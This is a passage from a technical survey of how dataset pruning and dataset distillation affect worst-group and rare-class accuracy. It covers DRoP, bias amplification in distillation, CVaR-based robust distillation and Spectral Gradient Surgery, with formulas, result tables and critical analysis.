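where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the threshold helps one class at the expense of the other, so the larger error is smallest where the two are equal:

$$\hat t = \frac{\mu_0\sigma_1 + \mu_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_0 + \sigma_1}$$

Ordinary training minimises the average error instead. It reaches $\hat t$ if the numbers of training examples $N_0$ and $N_1$ satisfy $N_0/N_1 = \sigma_0/\sigma_1$. The class with the larger standard deviation, which is the harder one, should therefore have more examples. With means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, equal numbers of examples give error rates of 4.8% and 12.1%. Keeping two examples of the harder class for each example of the other brings both rates to 9.1%. The average error rises by less than one percentage point.

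This works only if the pruning within each class is random. A method that instead removes the examples nearest each class mean will remove more from the narrow class, as the theory recommends, but those examples lie far from the threshold and the classifier already gets them right. The balance of examples near the threshold stays the same, so the threshold doesn't move. This may be why several pruning methods shift the class proportions in the right direction but improve results on the worst class only slightly.

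A deep network has no single $\sigma$ for each class, so DRoP uses error rates in its place. It trains a model on the full data, measures the accuracy $r_k$ of each class $k$ on held-out images, and keeps a fraction

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1 - r_k)$$

of that class at random, where $d$ is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep. Take two equally large classes with accuracies of 90% and 60%. To keep half of the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the easy class and 80% of the hard one. If a quota comes out above 100%, the method keeps the whole class and shares the surplus among the rest.

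Training VGG-19 on half of CIFAR-100 with DRoP, rather than on the full dataset, raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered average accuracy by just under six points. Giving hard classes more weight in the loss while training on all the data raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. On TinyImageNet, DRoP kept reducing the disparity between classes until 30–40% of the data remained.

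Vysogorets and colleagues also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Their pruning favored the minority groups, so the quotas apparently apply to groups rather than classes. This again requires group labels, because class labels don't distinguish waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water.

### When pruning helps weak groups

DRoP also challenges the claim that compression harms rare groups, because models trained on the data it selects perform more evenly across classes than models trained on the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a similar earlier result from Pote and colleagues (2023), who found that pruning with EL2N improved performance on the weaker classes when 80–90% of the data remained.

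Dharmasiri and colleagues' tables show how far the reply applies to groups without labels. The counts below compare worst-group accuracy after training on the hardest examples by EL2N with worst-group accuracy after training on a random sample of the same size, across the ten datasets.

| Data kept | Hardest examples better | Equal | Random sample better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
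| 10% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Keeping hard examples tends to help when roughly 10% to 40% of the data is kept, mostly on image datasets with a simple visual shortcut. It doesn't help on CivilComments at any of the four sizes. The benefit also depends on the score used to rank difficulty. With SelfSup at 40%, the hardest examples beat a random sample on only two datasets, and on one of these by 0.4 points.

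Fazla and Hashemi repeated part of the comparison at 10% of the data, with three training runs for each result. The hardest examples by EL2N again did well on Waterbirds (88.1%, against 62.2% for a random sample) and badly on MetaShift (35.2% against 66.0%). Results differed on UrbanCars-B, where Dharmasiri and colleagues found the hardest examples 12 points ahead of random selection and Fazla and Hashemi found them 23 points behind. At this size the outcome seems to depend on details of the training.

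Their own method separates the two kinds of difficulty that EL2N mixes. It first trains a network to rely on the spurious feature by giving extra weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss. It then trains a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its scores. The second network gains little from examples that the first already gets right, so it has to learn other features. Each example gets two scores, which are its average losses over the training of each network. The coreset consists of examples that are hard for the first network and, if there is room, others that span all levels of difficulty for the second.

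Compared with training on the full dataset, this coreset raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds, from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift and from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars-B, using 10% of the data and no group labels. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. This is good evidence that a compressed set can serve rare groups better than the data it came from. But the method works because it is designed around spurious features, and standard coreset methods have no step for handling them.

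### What distillation does to a biased dataset

Distillation synthesises images instead of selecting them, so a rare group can survive only in the features that the method matches. *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three kinds of bias. In Coloured MNIST, each digit usually has its own colour. In a modified version of the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, each garment usually appears against one kind of scene. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class usually has its own corruption, such as noise or motion blur. In CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, the training images are clean. In the main comparison, 95% of the training images followed the pattern, while in the test images the colour, scene or corruption gave no clue to the class.

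Colour bias lowered the accuracy of a model trained on the full dataset by about four points. It lowered the accuracy of models trained on data distilled with DSA, DM or MTT by more than 50 points at 10 images per class. Distillation also amplified background bias, though less. But corruption bias lowered the accuracy of the full-data model more than that of the models trained on distilled data.

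The averaging argument explains the difference fairly well. Averaging many red zeros still produces a red zero. But when a method blends many noisy or blurred pictures, much of the noise cancels and the result is somewhat blurred whatever the class, so the corruption no longer clearly indicates the label.

Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, varied the share of training images that follow the pattern. They used 50 distilled images per class and their own versions of the coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

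| Bias and share of images that follow it | Full set | DC | DSA | DM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, 0% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Colour, 80% | 98.5% | 86.9% | 95.3% | 74.2% |
| Colour, 95% | 95.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 12.9% |
| Corruption, 0% | 73.8% | 41.7% | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Corruption, 80% | 55.0% | 29.7% | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Corruption, 95% | 37.3% | 27.6% | 34.2% | 38.2% |
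| Corruption, 100% | 24.6% | 26.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |

At 95% corruption bias, DM slightly outperforms training on the full dataset, and at 100% it leads by 12 points. This is partly because a distilled model starts with less accuracy to lose, but DM also keeps a larger share of its accuracy. When bias rises from zero to 95%, DM keeps 73% of its accuracy and the full-data model keeps 51%.

With colour, DM degrades far more than DSA. This fits the fact that DSA matches gradients, which puts more emphasis on hard examples, and a digit in an unusual colour is likely to be hard.

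Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *FairDD*, put the problem for matching methods in a formula. If a method minimises squared error, the average features of its synthetic images for one class end up at

$$\bar\phi_S = \sum_a r_a\,\bar\phi_a$$

where $r_a$ is the share of group $a$ in the class and $\bar\phi_a$ is that group's average. A group with 5% of the images has 5% of the influence. The synthetic images can come close to this target without any one of them belonging to the small group. Cui and colleagues saw this happen: 5% of their original digits had unusual colours, and none of the ten images per class that DM produced did.

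Their remedy changes the weights. They train a separate network whose features pick up the bias, so that images with the usual colour crowd together in its feature space. They then estimate how crowded the space is around each image $x$,

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_i)\|\big)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the network's features and $K$ is a bell-shaped function that shrinks with distance. Each image receives a weight based on $1/\hat f(x)$, and the distillation matches the weighted average instead of the plain one. The method needs no group labels. These are its results at 50 IPC when 5% of the training images break the pattern:

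| Dataset | Random images | DM | DM, reweighted | DSA | DSA, reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured MNIST | 27.2% | 23.8% | 91.5% | 68.5% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST with backgrounds | 41.2% | 44.6% | 65.0% | 59.3% | 71.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 34.2% | 38.7% | 40.2% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

Reweighting gives large gains where distillation had amplified the bias and small gains elsewhere. On unbiased data, it lowered accuracy by at most about two points in the tests with DM. When only 0.5% of the digits broke the pattern, however, accuracy on Coloured MNIST still reached just 50% or so. On BFFHQ, a set of real faces where gender correlates with age, the gain was at most 6.2 points. The method also doesn't fit MTT, which doesn't use the real images during distillation. Images in thinly populated regions may be mislabelled, which is also a problem for EL2N in very small coresets.

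Random subsets do about as badly as DM on the coloured digits, and DSA does much better than either. Much of the harm therefore comes from training on so few images, and distillation does not necessarily add to it.

These experiments from 2024 used small images and mostly artificial biases. Zhou and colleagues added real photographs of faces and measured the largest accuracy gap between two groups within one class. On CelebA at 50 IPC, the gap was 40.3 points with DM, 24.9 with the full dataset and 22.9 with random images. This is worse for distillation than the coloured digits suggest, although the random images also gave lower overall accuracy (56.0%, against 64.6% for DM), which leaves less room for a gap. On BFFHQ the gap was slightly smaller with DM (60.9 points) than with the full data (66.4), so amplification is common but not universal. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter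 Alignment* (Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026) traces the amplification to unequal group sizes combined with differences in the groups' features, so equal sizes alone would not remove it.

Distillation usually gives every class the same number of images, so a rare class stays in the set, but its images may be poor. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets*, found that networks trained on the imbalanced data perform badly on rare classes and so guide the distillation of those classes poorly. *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (2025) identifies another source of bias in the soft labels, which come from a model trained on the same imbalanced data.

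Distillation can also help rare classes more than common ones. *D3S2* (2026) distils data for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in a picture, and scores each class by the overlap between its predicted and true regions. With 2% of the data from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, the method raised the average score of the five rarest classes from 6.5 to 19.8 and the average over all classes from 23.2 to 26.1. Random subsets contain almost no examples of the rarest classes, and their gain seems to come mainly from the model seeing them more often.

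## Group-robust distillation: training against the worst clusters

Cui and colleagues improved results for rare groups by changing what the distillation matches. A third view of compressed training sets is that any designer who wants a robust set has to add a term for robustness, because the standard objective has none. Waiting until the set is finished to address robustness may not work. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* (2026) argues that the usual ways of training models for unseen domains depend on the natural diversity of real data, which small synthetic sets lack.

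In a paper at ICLR 2025, Vahidian and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind for subgroups. It extends existing distillation methods such as IDC and GLaD. It needs no group labels because it forms its own groups by clustering the training images.

### Minimising the worst case

The method borrows from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution $P$. DRO minimises the loss on the worst distribution in a set around $P$:

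$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q\|P) \leq \Delta} F(\theta, Q)$$

Here $F(\theta, Q)$ is the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on distribution $Q$, $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and $\Delta$ limits that distance. When $\Delta = 0$, the set contains only $P$, and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

A lot depends on which distributions the set contains. If it allows any modest reweighting of individual examples, the worst case shifts weight to the examples with the highest losses, and some of those are mislabelled or just odd. Group DRO uses a narrower set, which consists of all mixtures of some given groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains nothing but the worst group. The problem then becomes, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write it,

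$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in G} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The choice of set can make an enormous difference. In one experiment in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with plain DRO and 56% with group DRO.

Group DRO is still vulnerable to changes inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this on Waterbirds by changing the mix of species within the minority group, and most of the methods compared lose much of their worst-group accuracy. Vahidian and colleagues apply DRO both across clusters and within each cluster, which in principle covers changes at both levels.

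### CVaR as a small DRO problem

A full DRO problem inside every cluster would be too expensive, so Vahidian and colleagues use CVaR instead. Let $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ be the losses in a cluster and $\tau$ the share of examples that counts as the tail. In the form given in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), with $\tau$ for the tail share,

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1, \quad 0 \leq q_i \leq \frac{1}{\tau n}$$

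This is DRO over reweightings that give each example at most $1/\tau$ times its ordinary weight of $1/n$. The worst such reweighting gives the maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses until the weights add up to one, so the worst-case loss is the average over the fraction $\tau$ of examples with the highest losses.

The cap also limits how much protection to expect. If a rare kind of image makes up 5% of a cluster, its weight can rise to 50% with $\tau = 0.1$ but only to 6.25% with $\tau = 0.8$.

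### The algorithm

Each round of distillation has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of real training images.
2. Within each class, assign every real image to the nearest synthetic one by Euclidean distance. The images that share a nearest synthetic image form a cluster.
3. Update the network on a loss that combines the average CVaR over the clusters with the highest CVaR of any cluster.
4. Update the synthetic images with the usual matching loss of the base method, computed on the updated network.

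With $K$ clusters $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the objective in the third step is

$$\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{CVaR}[F(\theta; c_i)] + \max_i \, \text{CVaR}[F(\theta; c_i)] \right]$$

For an example, take two clusters of five images and a tail of 40%, so that CVaR averages the two highest losses in each.

| Cluster | Losses | Average of all five | Average of the worst 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
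| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The plain averages are equal even though the model does very badly on one image in cluster A. The CVaR values average 1.075 and the higher one is 1.3, so the objective is 1.075 + 1.3 = 2.375. Because cluster A enters both terms, each of its two worst images has a weight of 0.75 in the total, while each of the two worst in B has 0.25 and the other six images have none. In practice, Vahidian and colleagues keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss alongside this objective to stabilise training, so those six images still have some influence.

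Below 10 IPC, each class has as many clusters as synthetic images. Larger sets use ten clusters per class, centred on ten randomly chosen synthetic images.

The fourth step does not change the matching loss. The robust objective affects the synthetic images only indirectly, by changing the model weights at which the method compares real and synthetic gradients. The real gradient is still an ordinary average over the batch, so a rare group counts in proportion to its size.

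In an earlier version of the paper, Vahidian and colleagues described a more direct approach that used the robust objective itself as the loss for the synthetic images. They estimated its gradient by making small random changes to the images and measuring the effect. The published version moves this procedure to an appendix and reserves it for cases where the matching loss has no usable gradient. The main robustness scores are the same in both versions.

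### What the method adds to IDC and GLaD

Vahidian and colleagues added the method to IDC and GLaD at 10 IPC and repeated the tests from their comparison with random photographs, including Cluster-min, the accuracy on the worst cluster of test images. The table shows the accuracy gains over unmodified IDC and GLaD, in percentage points.

| Test | IDC, CIFAR-10 | GLaD, CIFAR-10 | IDC, ImageNet-10 | GLaD, ImageNet-10 |
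| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Cluster-min | 1.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Blur | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Inverted colours | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

All twenty numbers are positive. But if accuracy under blur rises only as much as clean accuracy, the model is more accurate but no more robust. For IDC on CIFAR-10, the gains under noise and blur exceed the clean gain by about one point, which is similar to the variation in the noise and blur scores (0.7 to 1.1 points). For GLaD on CIFAR-10, the accuracy drop under blur grows from 9.8 to 11.2 points after the change.

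The clearest improvement is on Cluster-min. GLaD's gap between clean accuracy and accuracy on the worst cluster shrinks from 16.0 to 8.1 points on ImageNet-10 and from 6.5 to 3.5 on CIFAR-10. Cluster-min is also the test most similar to the training objective, since both group images by distance rather than by categories a person would recognize.

The choice of base method matters more than the robust objective. On CIFAR-10, GLaD with the robust objective reaches 46.7% on the worst cluster, while unmodified IDC reaches 63.3%. On ImageNet-10, the figures are 47.1% and 61.4%. Switching from GLaD to IDC therefore improves worst-cluster accuracy more than adding the robust objective to GLaD.

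The gains are at least consistent. On five other ten-class subsets of ImageNet, GLaD gained 4.1 to 5.3 points on the worst cluster and 1.8 to 3.6 on clean images. Vahidian and colleagues also tried three more base methods on CIFAR-10: IDM, DREAM (which matches representative real images) and PDD (which distils in several stages). These gained 0.3 to 0.8 points on clean images and 0.6 to 1.7 on the other tests.

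The benefit also extends to networks that were not used in the distillation. On ImageNet-10, a vision transformer gained 1.2 points with IDC and 2.4 with GLaD. In a transfer test, a network pretrained on a distilled 50-class subset of ImageNet and then fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species improved from 49.2% to 54.6%.

The extra computation is moderate. One loop of IDC took 70 seconds, and the CVaR calculation added 30.

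### Groups that people defined

Vahidian and colleagues ran two tests with benchmarks for subpopulation shift, using GLaD at 50 IPC.

| Benchmark and measure | GLaD | GLaD with the robust objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetaShift, average | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| MetaShift, worst group | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| ImageNetBG, average | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| ImageNetBG, worst group | 32.2% | 38.6% |

On the cats-and-dogs task from *MetaShift* (2022), worst-group accuracy rises by 5.7 points, well above the variation between runs (1.8 points before the change and 1.0 after). But average accuracy also rises by 3.6 points, so the gap between the two narrows by only 2.1 points, which could be noise.

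Worst-group accuracy is also low. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, so plain GLaD was hardly better than chance on its worst group, and the robust version is seven points better. Fazla and Hashemi obtained 66.0% from a random tenth of the real MetaShift images. The comparison is rough, because they used about 230 photographs against 100 distilled images and the training set-ups differ. But the table does not include random photographs, and a random subset of 100 might well have matched the distilled sets.

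ImageNetBG tests classification of nine kinds of object against backgrounds that were absent from training. The gain is 6.4 points for the worst group and 3.8 on average. However, Vahidian and colleagues do not define the groups behind their worst-group figure, and Yang and colleagues list no background labels or group sizes for this dataset.

Other benchmarks may not show similar gains. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms, including group DRO and CVaR training, on 12 full-size datasets that included these two. They found that the algorithms improved subgroup robustness under some kinds of shift but not others.

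Moslemi and colleagues object that the method works only with class labels and does not handle sensitive attributes such as gender, which is a fair description of its design. Clustering images by distance may separate bright outdoor scenes from dark indoor ones, which could be why results on MetaShift improved, but the method does nothing to make clusters match groups of people.

### The ablation

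Vahidian and colleagues measured each term's contribution by adding the terms to GLaD one at a time, at 10 images per class. ImageNet-A here is one of the ten-class subsets.

| Loss for the network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Cluster-min | ImageNet-A, clean | ImageNet-A, Cluster-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 46.7% | 40.2% | 53.9% | 40.5% |
| With average CVaR | 49.1% | 45.3% | 56.4% | 43.9% |
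| With maximum CVaR | 47.9% | 44.2% | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| With both | 50.2% | 46.7% | 57.5% | 45.8% |

The maximum, which is the part that comes from group DRO, helps slightly less on its own than the average does, even on the worst cluster. On CIFAR-10, the average alone gives 5.1 of the 6.5 points gained on the worst cluster. The average favours small clusters to some extent because it counts each cluster equally, so an image in a cluster of five has four times the weight of an image in a cluster of twenty.

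### A proof for one tail, experiments with another

The theoretical argument concerns how far a measured loss can mislead. Let $Q$ be a group in the population, $Q_N$ a sample of $N$ training examples from it, and $\theta^*$ the weights of a network trained on the synthetic set $S$. Vahidian and colleagues want the following to hold for some $r > 0$:

$$\limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N} \log \Pr\big[F(\theta^*, Q) > F(\theta^*, S \cup Q_N)\big] \leq -r$$

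In words, as the sample grows, the true loss on the group becomes exponentially less likely to exceed the loss measured on the sample and the synthetic images. The proof sketch starts from earlier results showing that errors in CVaR estimates shrink in this way. Minimising CVaR then also minimises the left-hand side, provided the tail fraction $\alpha$ is below one half. Finally, DRO is known to satisfy the condition, so a solution exists.

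The experiments use $\alpha = 0.8$. Vahidian and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1.0, and both clean accuracy and Cluster-min peaked at 0.8, so the best setting is outside the range the sketch covers.

The sketch differs from the experiments in other ways too. It describes a network trained on the synthetic images, while the algorithm applies its robust loss to a network trained on real ones. It also assumes unlimited samples from every group, which makes it little help for a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land. Its conclusion, that the loss on every group is no higher than the loss on the synthetic set, can't be right if taken literally. A network usually fits 100 synthetic images almost perfectly, yet the one trained on the robust GLaD set gets half of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong.

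A more basic uncertainty is which losses the method averages. The paper defines CVaR for a cluster $c$ as

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left\{ \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{z \in c} F(\theta; z)\,\mathbf{1}[F(\theta; z) \leq f_\alpha] + f_\alpha\Big(\alpha - \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{z \in c}\mathbf{1}[F(\theta; z) \leq f_\alpha]\Big)\right\}$$

where $f_\alpha$ is the smallest threshold with at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses at or below it. The formula selects losses below the threshold, which are the low ones. At $\alpha = 0.4$ it gives −0.25 for cluster A in the example and −0.55 for cluster B, the negatives of the averages of their two lowest losses. Minimising these values would push the lowest losses up, which nobody would want.

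The formula is standard in finance, where the variable is a profit. Low profits are the bad outcomes, and the minus sign turns them into a positive risk. Vahidian and colleagues appear to have put a loss where the profit belongs. One correction is to insert the negative of the loss, which gives the true CVaR, the average of the highest losses. The other is to drop the leading minus sign, which gives the average of the lowest losses. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the two corrections disagree even about which cluster is worse:

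| What the method averages | Cluster A | Cluster B | Worse cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The highest 80% of losses | 0.825 | 0.75 | A |
| The lowest 80% of losses | 0.375 | 0.65 | B |

The paper's stated aim and all its descriptions of CVaR as a measure of tail risk favour the first version, but one remark about the experiments favours the second. Vahidian and colleagues attribute the slight decline from $\alpha = 0.8$ to $\alpha = 1.0$ to large loss values that disturb the optimisation when all the samples are included. If the method averaged the highest losses, those values would already be present at 0.8, and going to 1.0 would add only the lowest fifth. The remark makes sense if $\alpha = 0.8$ leaves out the highest fifth.

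A different convention might seem to rescue the first version. In *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), as in much of the literature, $\alpha$ is a confidence level:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(X - t)_+\big] \right\}$$

where $(X - t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $t$, or zero. With this definition $\alpha = 0.8$ means the worst 20%, which is a genuine tail, and values near 1.0 would leave only the very largest losses. But Vahidian and colleagues describe 1.0 as using all the samples and low values as using only a small portion, so this can't be the convention they had in mind.

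The README of *Robust-Dataset-Distillation*, the project's GitHub repository, lists the commands for distilling and testing each dataset, but it does not define CVaR, and none of its example commands sets $\alpha$. It is therefore still unclear whether the reported gains come from averaging the highest losses or the lowest.

Neither answer supports the idea that training on tail risk produced the gains. If the method averages the highest 80% of losses, each image gets at most 1.25 times its ordinary weight within its cluster, so the result is close to a plain average. If it averages the lowest 80%, the CVaR terms leave out the hardest images in each cluster, including the exceptions that a model needs for rare groups.

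### Gains without a tail

The question of direction does not arise at $\alpha = 1.0$, where CVaR is the plain average loss of the cluster. Accuracy there was only slightly below the peak, and Vahidian and colleagues report that even their worst setting, $\alpha = 0.2$, clearly beat plain GLaD. Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 therefore remains when the objective does not focus on the tail of the losses. The clustering is a plausible cause. In the paper's visualisation of one ImageNet class, bonnets, GLaD's synthetic images bunch together in feature space, while those made with the robust objective spread more evenly over the real images.

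Clustering can't explain all of the gains, because the method also helps at 1 IPC, where each class has a single cluster. On ImageNet-10 at that size, IDC rose from 54.4% to 58.2% and GLaD from 33.5% to 36.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were about one point.

Two ordinary changes to the training may account for part of this. With a single cluster, the average and the maximum are the same number. Added to the cross-entropy loss, they make the total roughly three times as large, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. Vahidian and colleagues also increased the batch size for updating the network to 256, and they do not state whether plain GLaD had the same batch size. Their own results show how much the batch matters (CIFAR-10, 10 IPC):

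| Network batch size | Clean | Cluster-min |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLaD without the robust objective | 46.7% | 40.2% |
| 64 | 46.9% | 40.3% |
| 128 | 48.9% | 45.1% |
| 256 | 50.2% | 46.7% |
| 512 | 49.3% | 45.7% |

The gain disappears at a batch size of 64. Vahidian and colleagues attribute this to clusters with too few images for a precise calculation. Even if all 64 images belonged to one class, ten clusters would have about six images each. The explanation is statistically sound, because the CVaR of a small sample is too low on average, and for a single image it is just that image's loss. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) derives bounds on this bias.

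The number of clusters has a similar effect. At 50 IPC on CIFAR-10, GLaD with the robust objective reached 62.5% clean accuracy with ten clusters but only 59.9% with thirty, the same as plain GLaD. This fits the small-sample explanation but doesn't rule out a separate benefit from larger batches. The paper does not include a run of plain GLaD with batches of 256 and a higher learning rate, which would separate the two.

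## Distilling for unseen domains, balanced groups and wide margins

The CVaR method changes the network that distillation uses to compare real and synthetic images, but not the comparison itself. Three methods from 2026 add robustness in other parts of the process. Spectral Gradient Surgery (SGS) reinforces patterns that several image styles share. COBRA gives every group within a class the same weight in the matching target. C²R uses adversarial perturbations during distillation and focuses on the images that are easiest to push over a class boundary.

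### Patterns shared by several domains

Suppose a training set contains photographs, cartoons and sketches of dogs, and the trained model must recognise dogs in paintings. Distribution matching (DM) pulls the synthetic dog images towards the average features of all the real ones. That average mixes the shape of a dog with pencil lines and photographic texture. *Spectral Gradient Surgery for Domain-Generalizable Dataset Distillation* attributes DM's poor accuracy on unseen styles to this mixture.

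SGS tries to separate the ingredients each time it updates a synthetic image:

1. Compute the DM gradient once for each source domain. Each gradient is a grid of pixel values and shows how to change the image to bring the synthetic set closer to that domain.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each gradient, which rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns. For domain $s$, each pattern has a complex coefficient $G_s$, whose length is the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its position.
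3. At each frequency, measure how well the domains agree.
4. Average the coefficients over the domains, multiply by the agreement and transform back to pixels. This gives the shared part of the gradient.
5. Subtract the plain average from each domain's coefficients and transform back. This gives one domain-specific part per domain.

The measure of agreement is the resultant length, which comes from the statistics of angles. For $S$ source domains it is

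$$r = \frac{\left|\sum_{s=1}^{S} G_s\right|}{\sum_{s=1}^{S} |G_s|}$$

If two domains have coefficients 1 and 1, then $r = 2/2 = 1$ and the pattern keeps its full strength. If they have 1 and −1, then $r = 0/2 = 0$ and the pattern disappears from the shared part. Two equal waves a quarter of a wavelength apart, with coefficients 1 and $i$, give $r = \sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$.

SGS then updates the image $x$ with a learning rate $\eta$:

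$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\left(g + \lambda_c\, g^{\text{shared}} + \lambda_d\, g^{\text{domain}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the ordinary DM gradient, and $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ weight the added terms. SGS assigns the same number of synthetic images to each source domain, and the last term pulls each image towards the style of its own domain. Without it, the images would all drift towards a single style.

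The paper measures agreement by frequency because the same feature may appear in different places in different domains, which makes agreement at a single pixel meaningless. The Fourier transform only partly solves this problem, because moving a pattern changes the phase of its coefficient. A move of half a wavelength flips the coefficient's sign, so even a small move can disrupt agreement on fine patterns, though it has little effect on broad ones.

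If the angles at some frequency are random, the strength of the shared part provably shrinks in proportion to $1/S$ as the number of source domains $S$ grows. But the main benchmarks have only three source domains each. With three equally strong coefficients at random angles, the shared part still has a third of their strength on average, compared with about half under plain averaging. SGS therefore weakens domain-specific patterns but does not remove them. Like plain averaging, it keeps any spurious feature that all the source domains share.

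### Accuracy on the domain left out

Each of the main experiments leaves out one domain, distils the other three, and tests on the one left out. Digits-DG has four sources of digits: MNIST, MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, house numbers and computer-generated digits. PACS has seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. CORe50-Hard has ten kinds of object from four recording sessions with very different visual conditions. The table shows accuracy at 10 IPC, averaged over the four choices of left-out domain. DataDAM, which matches attention maps, and M3D, which matches higher-order feature statistics, are newer methods related to DM.

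| Training set | Digits-DG | PACS | CORe50-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full data | 83.1% | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Random images | 36.3% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Herding | 49.8% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| DataDAM | 51.9% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| M3D | 59.7% | 34.4% | 23.7% |
| DM | 65.1% | 35.6% | 27.4% |
| DM with SGS | 67.7% | 38.6% | 28.9% |

Plain DM beats random real images by 29 points on Digits-DG and by seven or eight on PACS and CORe50-Hard. This is better evidence than the ImageNet-R test that distilled sets can transfer to a new style better than equally small sets of real images. They are still far behind the full data. SGS closes 14% of the gap between DM and the full data on Digits-DG, 21% on PACS and 9% on CORe50-Hard, where its 1.5-point gain is no larger than the variation between runs.

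On PACS the gain depends heavily on which domain is missing. Accuracy rises from 48.0% to 53.8% on photographs and from 32.6% to 37.2% on sketches. The gains on cartoons (33.8% to 35.1%) and paintings (27.9% to 28.4%) are within the noise. A chart in the paper shows that existing DM methods do much better on the PACS domains used for distillation than on the missing one.

On the Digits-DG domains used for distillation, DM averages 79.1% accuracy and DM with SGS 78.9%. The drop on the missing domain is therefore 14.0 points for DM and 11.2 for DM with SGS. The smaller drop is a gain in robustness, because SGS did not raise accuracy on the familiar domains. The comparison needs averages across domains because MNIST is so easy that DM scores 85.3% on it when it is left out of distillation, more than on the three domains used in that run.

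An ablation on Digits-DG shows that the ordinary gradient remains essential:

| Gradients in the update | Accuracy on the missing domain |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary DM gradient | 65.1% |
| Shared part only | 64.9% |
| Domain-specific part only | 44.7% |
| Shared and domain-specific parts | 65.1% |
| All of them | 67.7% |

SGS's accuracy also depends on its starting images, which are real images drawn evenly from the source domains. When they are drawn at random from the whole training set instead, accuracy falls from 67.7% to 66.2%, 1.1 points above DM. The paper describes even sampling as part of its general set-up, so plain DM probably used it too. If DM did not use it, the new gradients account for less than half of the improvement.

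In its basic form, SGS needs domain labels. Without them, it can cluster the training images by style, using the means and standard deviations of their features, and treat the clusters as domains. The paper tests this by distilling one Digits-DG domain at a time and testing on the other three. Average accuracy at 10 IPC rose from 49.3% to 52.4%. With MNIST as the only source, training on 100 synthetic images gave about the same accuracy on the other three domains as training on the full MNIST source (45.5% and 45.3%). These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that clustering can recover the domains in an unlabelled mixture of photographs, cartoons and sketches.

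Another limitation is that all the experiments use DM or HDD-DM, a variant that compares features in a curved space. The same decomposition could in principle apply to gradient or trajectory matching, but the paper leaves that to future work.

### A target that gives each group equal weight

Datasets usually come with domain labels, because someone knows which images are sketches, for example. COBRA (Moslemi et al., ICML 2026) deals with groups within a class, such as men and women among faces labelled "old".

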